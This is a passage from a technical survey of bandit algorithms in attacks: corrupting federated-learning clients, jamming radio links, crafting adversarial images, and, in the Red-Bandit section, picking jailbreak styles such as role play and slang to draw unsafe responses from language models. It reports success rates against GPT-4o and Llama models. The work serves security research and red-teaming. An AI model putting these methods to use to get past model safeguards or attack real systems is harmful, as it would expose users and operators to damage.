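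Over 1,000 rounds the formula gives 42, but the plan of trying each corruption 30 times and then committing to one had a regret of about 35. The two figures are compatible because the limit applies only as $T$ grows. Over a million rounds, the same plan commits to the wrong corruption 22% of the time and loses about 22,000 successes on average.

The other limit, the $\sqrt{KT}$ rate, applies at any fixed $T$. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi show that for every rule there is a list on which regret is at least $\sqrt{KT}/20$. An attacker that sees one success or failure per round therefore needs at least 25 rounds per corruption to guarantee an average regret below 0.01. With 3,276 corruptions, that is about 82,000 rounds. More computing power doesn't help, because the attacker lacks information. It can do better only if trying one corruption reveals something about others.

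For long lists, this second limit usually matters more. *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits* (2024) shows that the logarithmic formula describes UCB's regret accurately only if the smallest gap, measured in standard deviations of the reward, is well above $\sqrt{K \log T / T}$. Below that level, the formula can be arbitrarily far off. With 120 corruptions and 1,000 rounds, the threshold is about 0.9 standard deviations. If each try either succeeds or fails, that can mean a gap of 45 percentage points, so the best corruption might have to succeed 70% of the time and every other one less than 25%.

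### Choosing which clients to corrupt

The list gets long quickly when each corruption is a combination of smaller choices. In vertical federated learning, clients hold different features of the same cases. Yao and colleagues attack this kind of system, and each of their arms is a set of clients to corrupt. Choosing two clients out of seven gives 21 possible arms, and choosing three out of 28 gives 3,276.

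The attacker has to solve two nested problems. The outer problem, choosing which clients to corrupt, is the bandit problem, and its reward is the success rate on a batch of cases. The inner problem is how to change the chosen clients' messages. The attacker may shift each value by at most a fixed fraction of the range of values in those messages, and it uses the server's predictions to estimate which changes bring it closer to success. It can query the server up to 2,000 times per case and stops as soon as the attack on that case works. A targeted attack succeeds when it forces a particular prediction, such as approval of a loan, while an untargeted attack succeeds when it moves the prediction away from a particular label.

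### Thompson sampling with a shorter list

Ordinary Thompson sampling keeps returning to every set from time to time. Yao and colleagues propose a version called Thompson sampling with the empirical maximum reward (E-TS), which stops considering sets that seem incapable of beating the best one. It works as follows:

1. During a warm-up period, the attacker runs ordinary Thompson sampling on all $K$ sets. The draw for each set comes from a normal distribution centred on the set's average reward so far, with variance $1/(n+1)$ after $n$ tries.
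2. After the warm-up, the attacker looks at the sets that have had at least a $1/K$ share of the rounds and finds the one with the highest average reward. This is the empirical best.
3. For every set, the attacker notes after each try the highest reward the set has earned so far, and averages these running maxima. If a set has earned 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, the running maxima are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5, and their average is 0.43.
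4. The attacker keeps only the sets for which this figure is at least as high as the average reward of the empirical best. If the empirical best averages 0.6, the set in the example drops out.
5. The attacker runs Thompson sampling on the remaining sets for one round, then returns to step 2.

Yao and colleagues call a set competitive if its expected running maximum, averaged over all rounds, is at least as high as the best set's mean reward:

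$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\tau \le t} r_\tau(a)\Big] \ge \mu^*.$$

If $D$ of the $K$ sets are competitive, their theorem bounds expected regret by

$$D\,O(\log T) + (K-D)\,O(1).$$

Under this bound, only the competitive sets add regret that grows with $T$. Each of the others adds a fixed amount, however long the attack lasts. If only 10 of the 3,276 sets were competitive, the bound would grow much more slowly with $T$ than if all of them were.

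The idea comes from *Multi-Armed Bandits with Correlated Arms* (2019), but the algorithm there knows in advance an upper limit on one arm's expected reward, given the reward it has just seen from another. By using the best arm often, it learns that certain other arms must be worse and can stop testing them. E-TS doesn't need this knowledge, which makes it more practical for an attacker. However, it then learns nothing about the other sets from using the best one. It also treats two sets that share a client as unrelated, although results for one would probably help predict results for the other.

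### What the experiments found

Yao and colleagues tested the attack on six datasets, with the features split among six to ten clients, and repeated each experiment ten times. They compared E-TS with ordinary Thompson sampling and with attacks that used a new random set in every round, one random set throughout, or the best set throughout.

E-TS reached success rates of 38% to 99% in targeted attacks and 41% to 99% in untargeted ones. Both E-TS and ordinary Thompson sampling approached the success rate of the best set of clients, but E-TS did so faster and more steadily. The best set did considerably better than the others on every dataset.

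E-TS's lead over ordinary Thompson sampling widened as the list grew. Yao and colleagues split FashionMNIST, a collection of small images of clothing, among 16 or 28 clients and let the attacker corrupt two or three of them. This gave lists of 120, 378, 560 and 3,276 sets of clients, and E-TS beat the baselines on all four. The paper also reports results for 11,440 and 12,870 arms, but these come from simulations that use random numbers in place of the attack's success rate.

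E-TS's performance depended heavily on the length of the warm-up. With 20 rounds on FashionMNIST, it could drop the best set and settle on a worse one. With 200 or 1,000 rounds, it lost most of its advantage over ordinary Thompson sampling. Yao and colleagues recommend a warm-up of $2K$ to $5K$ rounds, based on simulations with 100 and 500 arms.

Even with 80 warm-up rounds, the attacker's early choices could be wrong. In one FashionMNIST run with 21 pairs of clients, E-TS narrowed its list to a single pair that was not the best. It later dropped that pair, and from about round 140 it consistently chose the best one, while ordinary Thompson sampling was still exploring.

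Yao and colleagues also tried three defences. In randomised smoothing, the server adds random noise to the clients' messages and takes a majority vote over 100 noisy versions. Dropout changes the server's model so that it relies less on any single input. Manifold projection passes the messages through a network trained to reconstruct clean ones, which tends to remove the attacker's changes.

Smoothing, dropout and manifold projection all lowered the success rate of a targeted attack. Against an untargeted attack with smaller changes, smoothing and dropout had little effect, while manifold projection cut success by 35% to 72%. None stopped the attack completely. These defences lower the success rate of the sets on the list, but unlike defences that make the attacker's feedback less informative, they still let the attacker learn which set is best.

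### Does the E-TS guarantee hold?

The number of competitive sets, $D$, can grow with the number of rounds, $T$. A running maximum can only rise, so a set that is not competitive over 100 rounds may be competitive over 1,000. If each case in a batch is an independent trial, any set with some chance of success will eventually have a batch in which every case succeeds, which raises its running maximum to 1. As $T$ grows, every such set therefore becomes competitive, and the bound returns to the $K\,O(\log T)$ of ordinary Thompson sampling.

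How soon this happens depends on the batch size. Suppose the best set succeeds on 60% of cases and another on 40%. With 32 cases per batch, which Yao and colleagues used for the small CIFAR-10 photographs, the second set becomes competitive after about 160 rounds. With the 128 cases they used for FashionMNIST, it takes several hundred thousand rounds, because the success rate in a larger batch rarely strays far from its average. $D$ can therefore stay small throughout a realistic attack only if batches are large or the gaps are wide.

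The proof's bound on the number of tries of a non-competitive set also includes a large term that doesn't grow with $T$, $4K/\Delta(a)^2$. The corresponding figure for UCB is $8 \log T / \Delta(a)^2$, which is larger only when $\log T$ exceeds $K/2$. That requires about 36,000 rounds for 21 pairs of clients and more than $10^{26}$ for 120 pairs. The theorem therefore can't explain why E-TS did so well on long lists in the experiments.

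A more serious problem is that E-TS can permanently drop the best set. The definition of a competitive set takes the maximum over all rounds, but the attacker can compute it only from the rounds in which it used that set. Once a set drops out, its computed maximum stops changing, and the set can return only if the average reward of the empirical best set falls below that maximum.

The logarithmic bound can't hold for a warm-up of fixed length. Suppose two sets succeed on 60% and 50% of cases, with batches of 32, and the attacker tries each set twice during the warm-up, the minimum that Yao and colleagues assume. The better set's figure has about a 2.4% chance of ending up below 0.5. In some of these runs, the weaker set's average stays above that figure for the rest of the attack, so the attacker never tries the better set again. If this happens with probability $p$, expected regret is at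 least about $0.1pT$, which grows linearly because $p$ depends on the warm-up and not on $T$. Making the warm-up longer as $T$ grows would reduce $p$, but every set on the list would then need a growing number of tries, which E-TS is meant to avoid.

The published proof fails at the same point. It requires that, with high probability, the attacker chooses the best set in at least $1/K$ of the rounds. To show this, Yao and colleagues bound the probability that the attacker passes over the best set in a single round, then apply an inequality that works only if this bound is below 1. But for every gap between 0 and 1, their bound is greater than $2(K-1)$, which is at least 2, so the inequality doesn't apply. The experiments are still good evidence that E-TS often works, but the regret guarantee remains unproved.

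Even a valid bound would count rounds rather than queries. The table shows the maximum for each dataset, if every case in a batch takes all 2,000 queries:

| Dataset | Contents | Cases per round | Warm-up rounds | Most queries per round | Most queries in the warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Payment records | 32 | 50 | 64,000 | 3.2 million |
| Real-Sim | Tabular data | 512 | 50 | 1,024,000 | 51.2 million |
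| FashionMNIST | Images of clothing | 128 | 80 | 256,000 | 20.5 million |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs | 32 | 80 | 64,000 | 5.1 million |
| Caltech-7 | Photographs, described in six ways | 16 | 80 | 32,000 | 2.6 million |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 64 | 40 | 128,000 | 5.1 million |

The actual numbers of queries are lower because the search stops at the first success. The attacker needs fewer queries if it corrupts more clients, and more if the features are spread over more clients.

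For 3,276 sets, the recommended minimum warm-up of $2K$ is 6,552 rounds. At FashionMNIST's batch size, that means up to 1.7 billion queries on about 840,000 images, twelve times as many as the dataset contains.

### Attack styles as arms

A much shorter list avoids many of these difficulties. In *Red-Bandit*, Ziakas, Loo and colleagues (2025) use a bandit to red-team language models, which means testing them for harmful responses before release. The arms are ten broad styles of attack, such as role play, slang and historical scenarios. For each style, they trained a separate add-on that makes a small language model write test prompts in that style. They trained the add-ons without the model under test, by rewarding prompts that a safety classifier judged unsafe.

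During a test, the bandit picks a style, the matching add-on writes a prompt, and the model under test responds. The reward is 1 if a safety classifier judges the response unsafe and 0 otherwise. Ziakas and colleagues define regret in the standard way, as the expected total reward from using the best style in every round minus the bandit's expected total reward. The best style is chosen only from these ten, as written by their add-ons, so the attacker would have low regret against a model that resists all ten, even if an eleventh style worked every time.

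They tried two bandit rules: UCB, and an $\varepsilon$-greedy rule that uses the style with the best record 90% of the time and a random style otherwise. The main test used AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful requests, of which they kept a fifth, or 104, for testing. An attack counted as a success if the response contained none of the phrases on a list of typical refusals. The table gives success rates in per cent and compares them with the best competing method for each model:

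| Model under test | One try: UCB | One try: $\varepsilon$-greedy | One try: best competitor | Ten tries: UCB | Ten tries: $\varepsilon$-greedy | Ten tries: best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 61.5 | 73.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.2 |
| Vicuna-7B | 63.5 | 71.2 | 82.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.3 |
| Llama2-7B | 33.7 | 39.4 | 18.3 | 99.0 | 96.2 | 46.1 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.8 | 35.6 | 61.4 | 98.1 | 97.1 | 92.7 |
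| GPT-4o-mini | 24.0 | 31.2 | 55.6 | 92.2 | 94.2 | 88.3 |
| GPT-4o | 29.8 | 36.6 | 48.2 | 93.3 | 85.6 | 82.4 |

With one try per request, the bandit methods lost to the best competitor on every model except Llama2-7B, but with ten tries they won on all six. On HarmBench, a second benchmark that uses a trained classifier to judge success, UCB with 20 tries beat all the competing methods on five of six models. Its largest lead was 85% to 20%, on Llama2-7B.

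The ten-try results are not evidence of low regret. A request counts as a success if any of its ten prompts works, which rewards variety, whereas an attacker with no regret would use the best style every time. On GPT-4o, the best competitor succeeded on 48.2% of single tries. Ten independent tries at that rate would succeed at least once on 99.9% of requests, but the competitor reached only 82.4%, so its ten prompts must often have failed together. UCB succeeded on 29.8% of single tries and reached 93.3% with ten, close to the 97.1% that independent tries would give.

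To measure what the bandit contributes, Ziakas and colleagues ran the attack on Llama-3.1-8B with and without it. With an untrained prompt writer, choosing styles with a bandit instead of at random raised one-try success from 38.5% to 50.9%. With the trained add-ons, it raised success only from 55.8% to 58.7%, a difference of three requests out of 104. One likely reason is that training made the weaker styles more effective, so choosing at random reduced success less.

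Ziakas and colleagues report success rates rather than measured regret. Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026) measured regret in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* and found that average regret against the best single option in hindsight generally falls as the exploration period gets longer.

### What the winning style tells an auditor

Ziakas and colleagues suggest that the styles the bandit uses most reveal where a model is weakest. If that were reliable, different bandit rules would favour the same style on the same model. They did so on only one of the four models for which the paper gives a breakdown:

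| Model under test | UCB's most-used style | $\varepsilon$-greedy's most-used style |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hypotheticals (17.2%) | Hypotheticals (75.7%) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Historical scenario (34.7%) | Uncommon dialects (71.3%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | Historical scenario (22.7%) | Uncommon dialects (45.6%) |
| GPT-4o | Historical scenario (23.7%) | Slang (45.8%) |

The $\varepsilon$-greedy rule tends to stay with whichever style does well early, so a style's high share of tries may reflect a lucky start. UCB spreads its tries more evenly. On GPT-4o it gave each of the other nine styles between 7% and 10% of its tries, and these shares are too close to rank the nine.

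The lower bound for individual arms shows why the tests can't answer the question. With 104 requests and ten tries each, a test has at most 1,040 rounds. If the best style succeeds 35% of the time and another succeeds 30%, $\log T / \mathrm{kl}$ is about 1,230 tries for the weaker style alone, which is more than the whole test allows. A bandit could have low regret in such a test without finding out which of the two is better, because choosing the weaker one loses only 0.05 successes per round on average.

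An auditor would learn more from each style's success rate, with its margin of uncertainty, than from how often the bandit chose it. To compare styles, the auditor could try all ten equally often, which gives about 100 tries each and a standard error of at most five percentage points for each success rate. That is enough to identify a style that works far better than the rest, but not to rank styles that are only a few points apart.

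## What changes when the corruption can vary continuously?

Many corruptions can vary continuously. A jammer can transmit at any power up to its maximum, and an attacker who falsifies a sensor reading can shift it by any amount. UCB begins by trying every arm once, so with infinitely many settings it never finishes this first step. The $\sqrt{KT}$ limit also grows with the number of arms, reaching $T$ when there are as many arms as rounds. An attacker can still achieve sublinear regret if nearby settings have similar effects.

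### Learning from nearby settings

Suppose that a jamming attack worked at exactly one power level and failed at all others. After a million tries at different levels, the attacker would almost certainly have missed the right one, and its failures would give no clue about where to look next. To rule out such cases, the theory assumes that the average reward $\mu(x)$ of a setting $x$ cannot change too abruptly. The Lipschitz condition limits the change in proportion to the distance:

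$$|\mu(x) - \mu(y)| \le L\,\|x - y\|.$$

The Hölder condition is more general and allows an exponent $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$|\mu(x) - \mu(y)| \le L\,\|x - y\|^{\alpha}.$$

When $\alpha = 1$, the Hölder condition is the same as the Lipschitz condition. A smaller exponent allows the average reward to change more sharply between nearby settings. For example, if $L = 1$ and two settings are 0.01 apart, their average rewards can differ by at most 0.01 when $\alpha = 1$, but by up to 0.1 when $\alpha = 1/2$.

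Under either condition, the attacker can place a grid over the settings and treat the grid points as an ordinary list of arms. *Bandits and Experts in Metric Spaces* (2013) traces the problem to Agrawal's 1995 work. It calls the grid approach extremely naive but shows that it is nearly optimal if the attacker knows the number of rounds and chooses the spacing well.

### A jammer with three choices

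The jammer studied by Amuru and colleagues attacks a transmitter and receiver that exchange data packets. In each round it chooses a signal type (random noise or one of two standard digital formats, BPSK and QPSK), an average power $J$, and a pulse fraction $\rho$, the share of time it spends transmitting. Because it uses no power between pulses, it can transmit at power $J/\rho$ during them.

The pulse fraction matters a great deal. The table applies the paper's error formula to a victim that uses BPSK with 100 times the power of the background noise, and a jammer that uses BPSK with an average of 10 times the noise power:

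| Pulse fraction | Share of symbols the receiver gets wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 (continuous) | practically none |
| 0.2 | 0.02% |
| 0.1 | 2.5% |
| 0.078 | 3.5% |
| 0.05 | 2.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.5% |

Long pulses are too weak to cause errors, and very short ones leave most of the message untouched. The best fraction of the message to jam depends on the victim's format and power, which the jammer does not know.

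The jammer estimates the packet error rate (PER) from the share of the receiver's acknowledgements that are missing. Its reward is

$$\frac{\max(\text{PER} - \text{target},\, 0)}{J}.$$

With a target of 0.8, the jammer receives a reward of 0.05 for an error rate of 0.9 at power 2, but only 0.04 for an error rate of 1 at power 5. It receives nothing for an error rate of 0.7 at any power. The jammer has to estimate the error rate from several packets before it applies the target. If it scored each packet separately, it would receive $0.2/J$ for a lost packet and nothing for a delivered one, so the average reward would be proportional to the error rate and the target would have no effect.

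### Are the error rates really continuous?

Most work on continuous bandits assumes the Hölder condition. Amuru and colleagues instead prove it for their jammer, with exponent 1. The argument for the symbol error rate has three steps:

1. The received signal is the victim's signal plus the jammer's signal plus noise with a bell-shaped distribution. The receiver makes an error when the total falls on the wrong side of a decision boundary.
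2. A small change in the jammer's amplitude shifts the bell curve slightly, which moves only a small amount of probability across the boundary.
3. Amplitude is the square root of power, and the square root is very steep near zero. The proof therefore requires a minimum power $J_{\min}$, which gives a constant of $L = \sqrt{1/(2\pi J_{\min})}$.

The published proof drops higher-order terms in the second step, but the conclusion holds without this approximation because the height of a bell curve is bounded. The worked example for pulsed signals contains a more important mistake. The error rate there is a sum of three parts, each with its own constant, and the paper sets $L$ to three times the smallest constant when it should be three times the largest. Correcting $L$ doesn't change the rate at which regret grows, but a jammer that used the smaller value would choose too coarse a grid.

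The packet error rate is also continuous, but it can be far steeper. In the simulations, a packet has 10,000 symbols and fails if at least a tenth of them are wrong. If symbol errors are independent, the packet error rate rises from about 2% to 98% as the symbol error rate goes from 9.4% to 10.6%. At its steepest, it rises about 130 times as fast as the symbol error rate, so a jammer that learns from acknowledgements faces a much larger $L$ than one that could count wrong symbols.

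### How fine should the grid be?

Suppose the jammer chooses from $M$ evenly spaced power levels and $M$ evenly spaced pulse fractions, both scaled to run from 0 to 1. The best setting then lies within $\sqrt{2}/M$ of a grid point. With exponent 1, using that grid point adds at most $\sqrt{2}L/M$ to the regret per round. Over $T$ rounds, this adds up to at most $T/M$, ignoring constants.

The jammer must also find the best of the $M^2$ grid points. UCB's regret on a list of that length is of order $\sqrt{M^2\,T \log T}$, so the learning error is $M\sqrt{T \log T}$. A finer grid reduces the first error and increases the second, and the total is smallest, up to a constant, when they are equal:

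$$\frac{T}{M} = M\sqrt{T \log T} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad M = \left(\frac{T}{\log T}\right)^{1/4}.$$

Substituting this $M$ into either side gives regret of order

$$T^{3/4}(\log T)^{1/4}.$$

For 100,000 rounds, $M$ is about 10, and the grid error and learning error are each a little over 10,000. With $M = 3$, the grid error alone would be about 33,000, and with $M = 100$, the learning error would exceed the number of rounds. The bound on average regret falls slowly, dropping below 0.01 per round only after about two billion rounds. The bound also grows with $\sqrt{L}$, so a reward that is 130 times as steep multiplies it by about 11, which is enough to make it vacuous at 100,000 rounds.

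The calculation requires $T$, which a jammer may not know in advance. Amuru and colleagues solve this by dividing the attack into phases of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on. At the start of each phase, the jammer computes a finer grid for the new length, discards its old data and restarts UCB. The loss from discarding data is limited because each phase is twice as long as the one before, so the bounds for all the phases add up to at most about 2.5 times the bound for the last one.

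No algorithm can improve on the exponent of 3/4 without assuming more than the Lipschitz condition. Slivkins proves this with a reward function that equals 1/2 everywhere except on a bump of height $\epsilon$ and width about $\epsilon$. With two continuous settings, the bump could be in roughly $1/\epsilon^2$ places, and checking each takes about $1/\epsilon^2$ tries, so finding it takes about $1/\epsilon^4$ rounds. If $\epsilon$ is about $T^{-1/4}$, the attacker spends a large share of its $T$ rounds away from the bump and loses about $\epsilon T = T^{3/4}$. With $d$ continuous settings, the same argument gives $T^{(d+1)/(d+2)}$, which is $T^{2/3}$ for one setting and about $T^{0.92}$ for ten.

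Few real victims respond the same way to every setting outside one small region. If broad regions are clearly bad, an attacker can save rounds by refining the grid only where results are good. The zooming algorithm that Slivkins describes does this by surrounding each setting it has tried with a ball whose radius is the current margin of uncertainty about that setting. Untried settings inside the ball are too similar to the one at its center to be worth testing yet. Repeating a setting shrinks its ball, and the algorithm adds a new setting wherever a gap opens. Gaps open mostly around good settings because the algorithm uses those most often. The algorithm's worst-case regret is no better than the fixed grid's, but its regret is lower on easier problems.

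### The jammer in simulation

Amuru and colleagues first fixed the power and compared the jammer with the best strategy possible with full knowledge of the victim. Against the BPSK victim in the table above, the jammer learned to use BPSK with a pulse fraction of 0.078, which matches the known optimum. With an unknown phase offset between the two signals, it settled on 0.051, while the optimum was 0.06. These tests show that the grid search works, but the jammer observed the symbol error rate directly, which is much richer feedback than acknowledgements would give.

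The choice of grid mattered as much as the theory suggests. A simpler rule with a fixed grid of 20 pulse fractions came close to the optimum against QPSK but did badly against BPSK. The best fraction against BPSK is 0.078, and the nearest fractions on the grid, 0.05 and 0.1, each cause less than three quarters of the achievable errors.

Learning took longer when the power could vary freely and the feedback was packet errors. In a phase of 100,000 rounds, the UCB version needed more than 50,000 to converge, while a version that permanently drops clearly inferior settings needed about 10,000. Amuru and colleagues do not recommend dropping settings if the victim changes strategy, because a setting that is poor against one strategy may be the best against another.

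The $T^{3/4}$ rate still holds if the victim picks its power and format at random from a fixed distribution, independently of the jammer. When the victim changed its power quickly and less regularly, the jammer failed to keep up because it averaged over its whole history. It tracked the changes once it used only recent data, in windows of 25,000 rounds. To avoid starting each window from nothing, it followed its old estimates for the first half while collecting data for the new ones. Only simulations support this fix, and if the victim changed much faster than the window, most of the jammer's data would be outdated.

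Long windows and phases are a problem for a jammer with little time. Thornton and Buehrer (2022), in *Linear Jamming Bandits*, limited the attack to 10,000 packets and assumed an unknown phase offset. Three signal types and 100 values each for power and pulse fraction gave 30,000 arms, so UCB could not try each arm even once. On a coarser grid, with only five values per setting, every algorithm they tested settled on a poor strategy.

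Their alternative describes each arm by three statistics: its average reward, how often its reward exceeded a threshold, and its highest reward. Thompson sampling then learns one set of weights that predicts any arm's reward from these statistics. The second and third statistics help because even the best setting often causes no errors when the phases line up badly. The method converged about ten times faster than UCB, but it is not guaranteed to reach the best setting. When it had to learn both power and pulse fraction, it had not reached the best setting after 10,000 packets.

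More recent jamming research has pursued different goals. In *An Algorithm for Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification with Combinatorial Exploration* (2025), a jammer has a finite set of waveforms, only one of which affects the receiver. It can transmit several together and observe a noisy signal of whether the effective one was among them. Testing in groups saves many rounds, but the aim is to identify the right waveform at the end, which corresponds to simple regret. *Harvest and Jam* (2025) studies a jammer that interferes with sensors reporting to a remote estimator. It shows that the estimator's expected error stays bounded whatever the jammer does, provided that enough packets still get through under the worst attack, but it does not bound the jammer's regret. Neither result improves on the 2014 regret bound for continuous settings.

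### Gaussian-process UCB

With a grid, the similarity of nearby settings affects only where the points are placed. UCB then treats each point separately, so a result at one point doesn't update the estimate for its neighbour. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009) analyses Gaussian-process UCB (GP-UCB), which uses every result to update its estimates for all settings at once.

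The attacker starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible reward functions $f$. In a Gaussian process, the rewards at any finite set of settings have a joint normal distribution. A kernel $k(x, x')$ specifies how strongly the rewards at two settings are correlated. The squared exponential kernel is a common choice:

$$k(x, x') = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x - x'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

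Rewards at settings much closer than the length scale $\ell$ are nearly equal, while those several length scales apart are almost unrelated.

Suppose that the attacker has tried $t$ settings and observed the results $y_t$, each with normally distributed noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Let $G_t$ be the matrix of kernel values between the settings it has tried, and $k_t(x)$ the list of kernel values between those settings and a new one, $x$. The updated distribution at $x$ has mean and variance

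$$m_t(x) = k_t(x)^{\top}(G_t + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} y_t,$$

$$s_t^2(x) = k(x, x) - k_t(x)^{\top}(G_t + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_t(x).$$

The mean is a weighted sum of past results, and the variance falls near settings that the attacker has tried. GP-UCB then picks the setting with the highest upper confidence bound:

$$x_{t+1} = \arg\max_x \; m_t(x) + \sqrt{\beta_{t+1}}\, s_t(x),$$

where $\beta_{t+1}$ sets the width of the margin and grows slowly over time.

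For example, suppose that the length scale is 0.1, the noise variance is 0.25 and $\sqrt{\beta} = 2$. The attacker tries one setting and observes a reward of 0.8, where the prior mean is 0:

| Distance from the first try | Mean | Standard deviation | Upper confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 1.53 |
| 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 1.79 |
| 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.94 | 2.12 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 2.01 |

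The next try will be about 0.14 away, which is close enough to benefit from the good first result and far enough for the reward to be uncertain. Attackers have also used GP-UCB to tune attacks on contextual bandits.

### Regret and information

The regret bound for GP-UCB rests on the fact that a costly mistake is also informative. If the confidence bounds hold, the regret in a round is at most $2\sqrt{\beta_t}\,s_{t-1}(x_t)$, for the same reason as in ordinary UCB. A large loss is therefore possible only at a setting whose reward is still very uncertain. Observing the reward there yields information about $f$ equal to

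$$\frac{1}{2}\log\left(1 + \frac{s_{t-1}^2(x_t)}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Let $\gamma_T$ be the most information that any $T$ observations could yield. This maximum information gain limits the sum of the variances $s_{t-1}^2(x_t)$, and so limits how often the attacker can make large mistakes. With high probability, regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{T \beta_T \gamma_T}.$$

The size of $\gamma_T$ depends on how closely the rewards of different settings are related. With the noise variance of the example, trying one setting 1,000 times gives about 4 units of information, while trying 1,000 unrelated settings once each gives about 805. In the unrelated case, $\gamma_T$ grows in proportion to $T$ and the bound is useless, which again shows that the attacker needs a continuity assumption.

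For the squared exponential kernel with $d$ continuous settings, $\gamma_T$ is of order $(\log T)^{d+1}$. Together with the margin $\beta_T$, this gives regret of order $\sqrt{T(\log T)^{d+2}}$. For any fixed $d$, the bound grows at close to $\sqrt{T}$, but the power of the logarithm makes it weak in practice. With two settings and constants ignored, it falls below the grid's $T^{3/4}(\log T)^{1/4}$ only after about two billion rounds.

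*Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization* (Iwazaki, 2025) removes the dimension from the exponent, proving a bound of order $\sqrt{T(\log T)^2}$ for the same algorithm. GP-UCB concentrates on settings near the best one, where repeated tries yield little new information. The old analysis allowed for the possibility that it gathers as much information as possible, which would require spreading its tries over the whole range. By the same rough comparison, the new bound is below the grid's after about 100 rounds.

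That comparison makes the new bound look better than it is, because its hidden constants depend on the number of settings, $d$. Iwazaki notes that regret could grow faster than $T$ if $d$ increased even as slowly as $\log T$. The paper also gives a bound of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, for Matérn kernels, which allow rougher functions. This result requires $2\nu + d \le \nu^2$, where $\nu$ is the kernel's smoothness parameter. The popular choice $\nu = 5/2$ satisfies this for one continuous setting but not for two.

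Takeno and Iwazaki (2026), in *On Regret Bounds of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization*, extended the improvement in $T$ to a version of Thompson sampling. They also proved that the regret it exceeds with probability $\delta$ can grow as a power of $1/\delta$, so its rare bad runs can be very bad. An attacker with only one chance therefore has reason to prefer GP-UCB, whose regret bound grows only with the logarithm of $1/\delta$.

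### Smoothness, dimension and the real victim

These improved bounds assume that nature draws the reward function at random from the attacker's prior. A real victim has one fixed response, and its designer may have chosen it to be hard to learn. Scarlett, Bogunovic and Cevher (2017), in *Lower Bounds on Regret for Noisy Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, studied fixed functions that are smooth in the sense of having a bounded norm under the kernel. They hid a narrow peak in one of many possible places, much as in the bump argument, and worked out how narrow the peak could be without breaking the smoothness condition. The table compares their lower bounds with those for Lipschitz functions:

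| What the attacker can assume | One setting | Two settings | Ten settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz | $T^{0.67}$ | $T^{0.75}$ | $T^{0.92}$ |
| Matérn, $\nu = 5/2$ | $T^{0.58}$ | $T^{0.64}$ | $T^{0.83}$ |
| Squared exponential | $\sqrt{T}\,(\log T)^{0.25}$ | $\sqrt{T}\,(\log T)^{0.5}$ | $\sqrt{T}\,(\log T)^{2.5}$ |

A smooth function can't have a tall, narrow peak, so the attacker has fewer places to check. But the number of places still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Bayesian Optimization* (Shukla, Willmott and colleagues, 2019) therefore reduces the number of dimensions before using a Gaussian process to attack image classifiers.

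The attacker also has to choose the kernel, and in a black-box attack it can only guess how smoothly the victim responds. The squared exponential kernel, a natural guess, would be wrong for the jammer, whose reward is exactly zero wherever the error rate is below the target and positive elsewhere. A function drawn from a Gaussian process with that kernel cannot be constant over a whole region unless it is constant everywhere, so the kernel's GP-UCB bound doesn't cover this jammer. The weaker bound for the grid does, because it requires only the Lipschitz condition.

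## How do bandit methods find small changes that fool a neural network?

An attacker that alters a photograph can have hundreds of thousands of continuous settings to choose, one for each colour value of each pixel, whereas a jammer has two. A grid cannot cover so many dimensions, so attackers look for any change that works, rather than the best one, by moving in small steps from the original image.

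### Attacks that see only the output

An adversarial example is an input with a small change that makes a model misbehave. Let $x$ be an image, $y$ its correct label and $L(x, y)$ the victim's loss, which is high when the victim gives the correct label a low probability. The attacker looks for

$$x' = \arg\max_{\|x' - x\| \le \epsilon} L(x', y)$$

and succeeds once the victim's label changes. The limit $\epsilon$ usually applies to the largest change in any single value. If colour values run from 0 to 1 and $\epsilon = 0.05$, no value may move by more than a twentieth of its range.

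In the query-only setting, the attacker can submit a limited number of inputs and see the outputs. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) distinguishes victims that return a probability for each label from those that return only the label. According to *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), the strongest attacks need only dozens of queries when the victim returns probabilities, but thousands when it returns only labels. All the attacks below use probabilities or similar scores.

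### Estimating a gradient from queries

The gradient $\nabla L$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. An attacker can measure it by shifting one colour value at a time and noting how the loss changes. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, calculate that measuring one gradient this way would take 268,204 queries for Inception-v3, an image classifier with 268,203 input values.

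A cheaper method, natural evolution strategies (NES), shifts all the values at once. The attacker draws $q$ random directions $u_k$ from a standard normal distribution, queries the victim a small distance $\delta$ ahead and behind along each one, and computes

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{k=1}^{q} \frac{L(x + \delta u_k) - L(x - \delta u_k)}{2\delta}\, u_k.$$

The fraction is the slope of the loss along $u_k$. The estimate weights each direction by its slope, so steeper directions contribute more and downward-sloping ones are reversed. If the loss is nearly linear over such short distances, the estimate is correct on average.

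Suppose an image has just two values and the loss near it is $1 + 3z_1 + z_2$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the changes to those values. The true gradient is $(3, 1)$. With $\delta = 0.1$, two random directions might give:

| Direction | Loss ahead | Loss behind | Slope | Slope × direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, −0.6) | 1.18 | 0.82 | 1.8 | (1.44, −1.08) |
| (0.5, 1.2) | 1.27 | 0.73 | 2.7 | (1.35, 3.24) |

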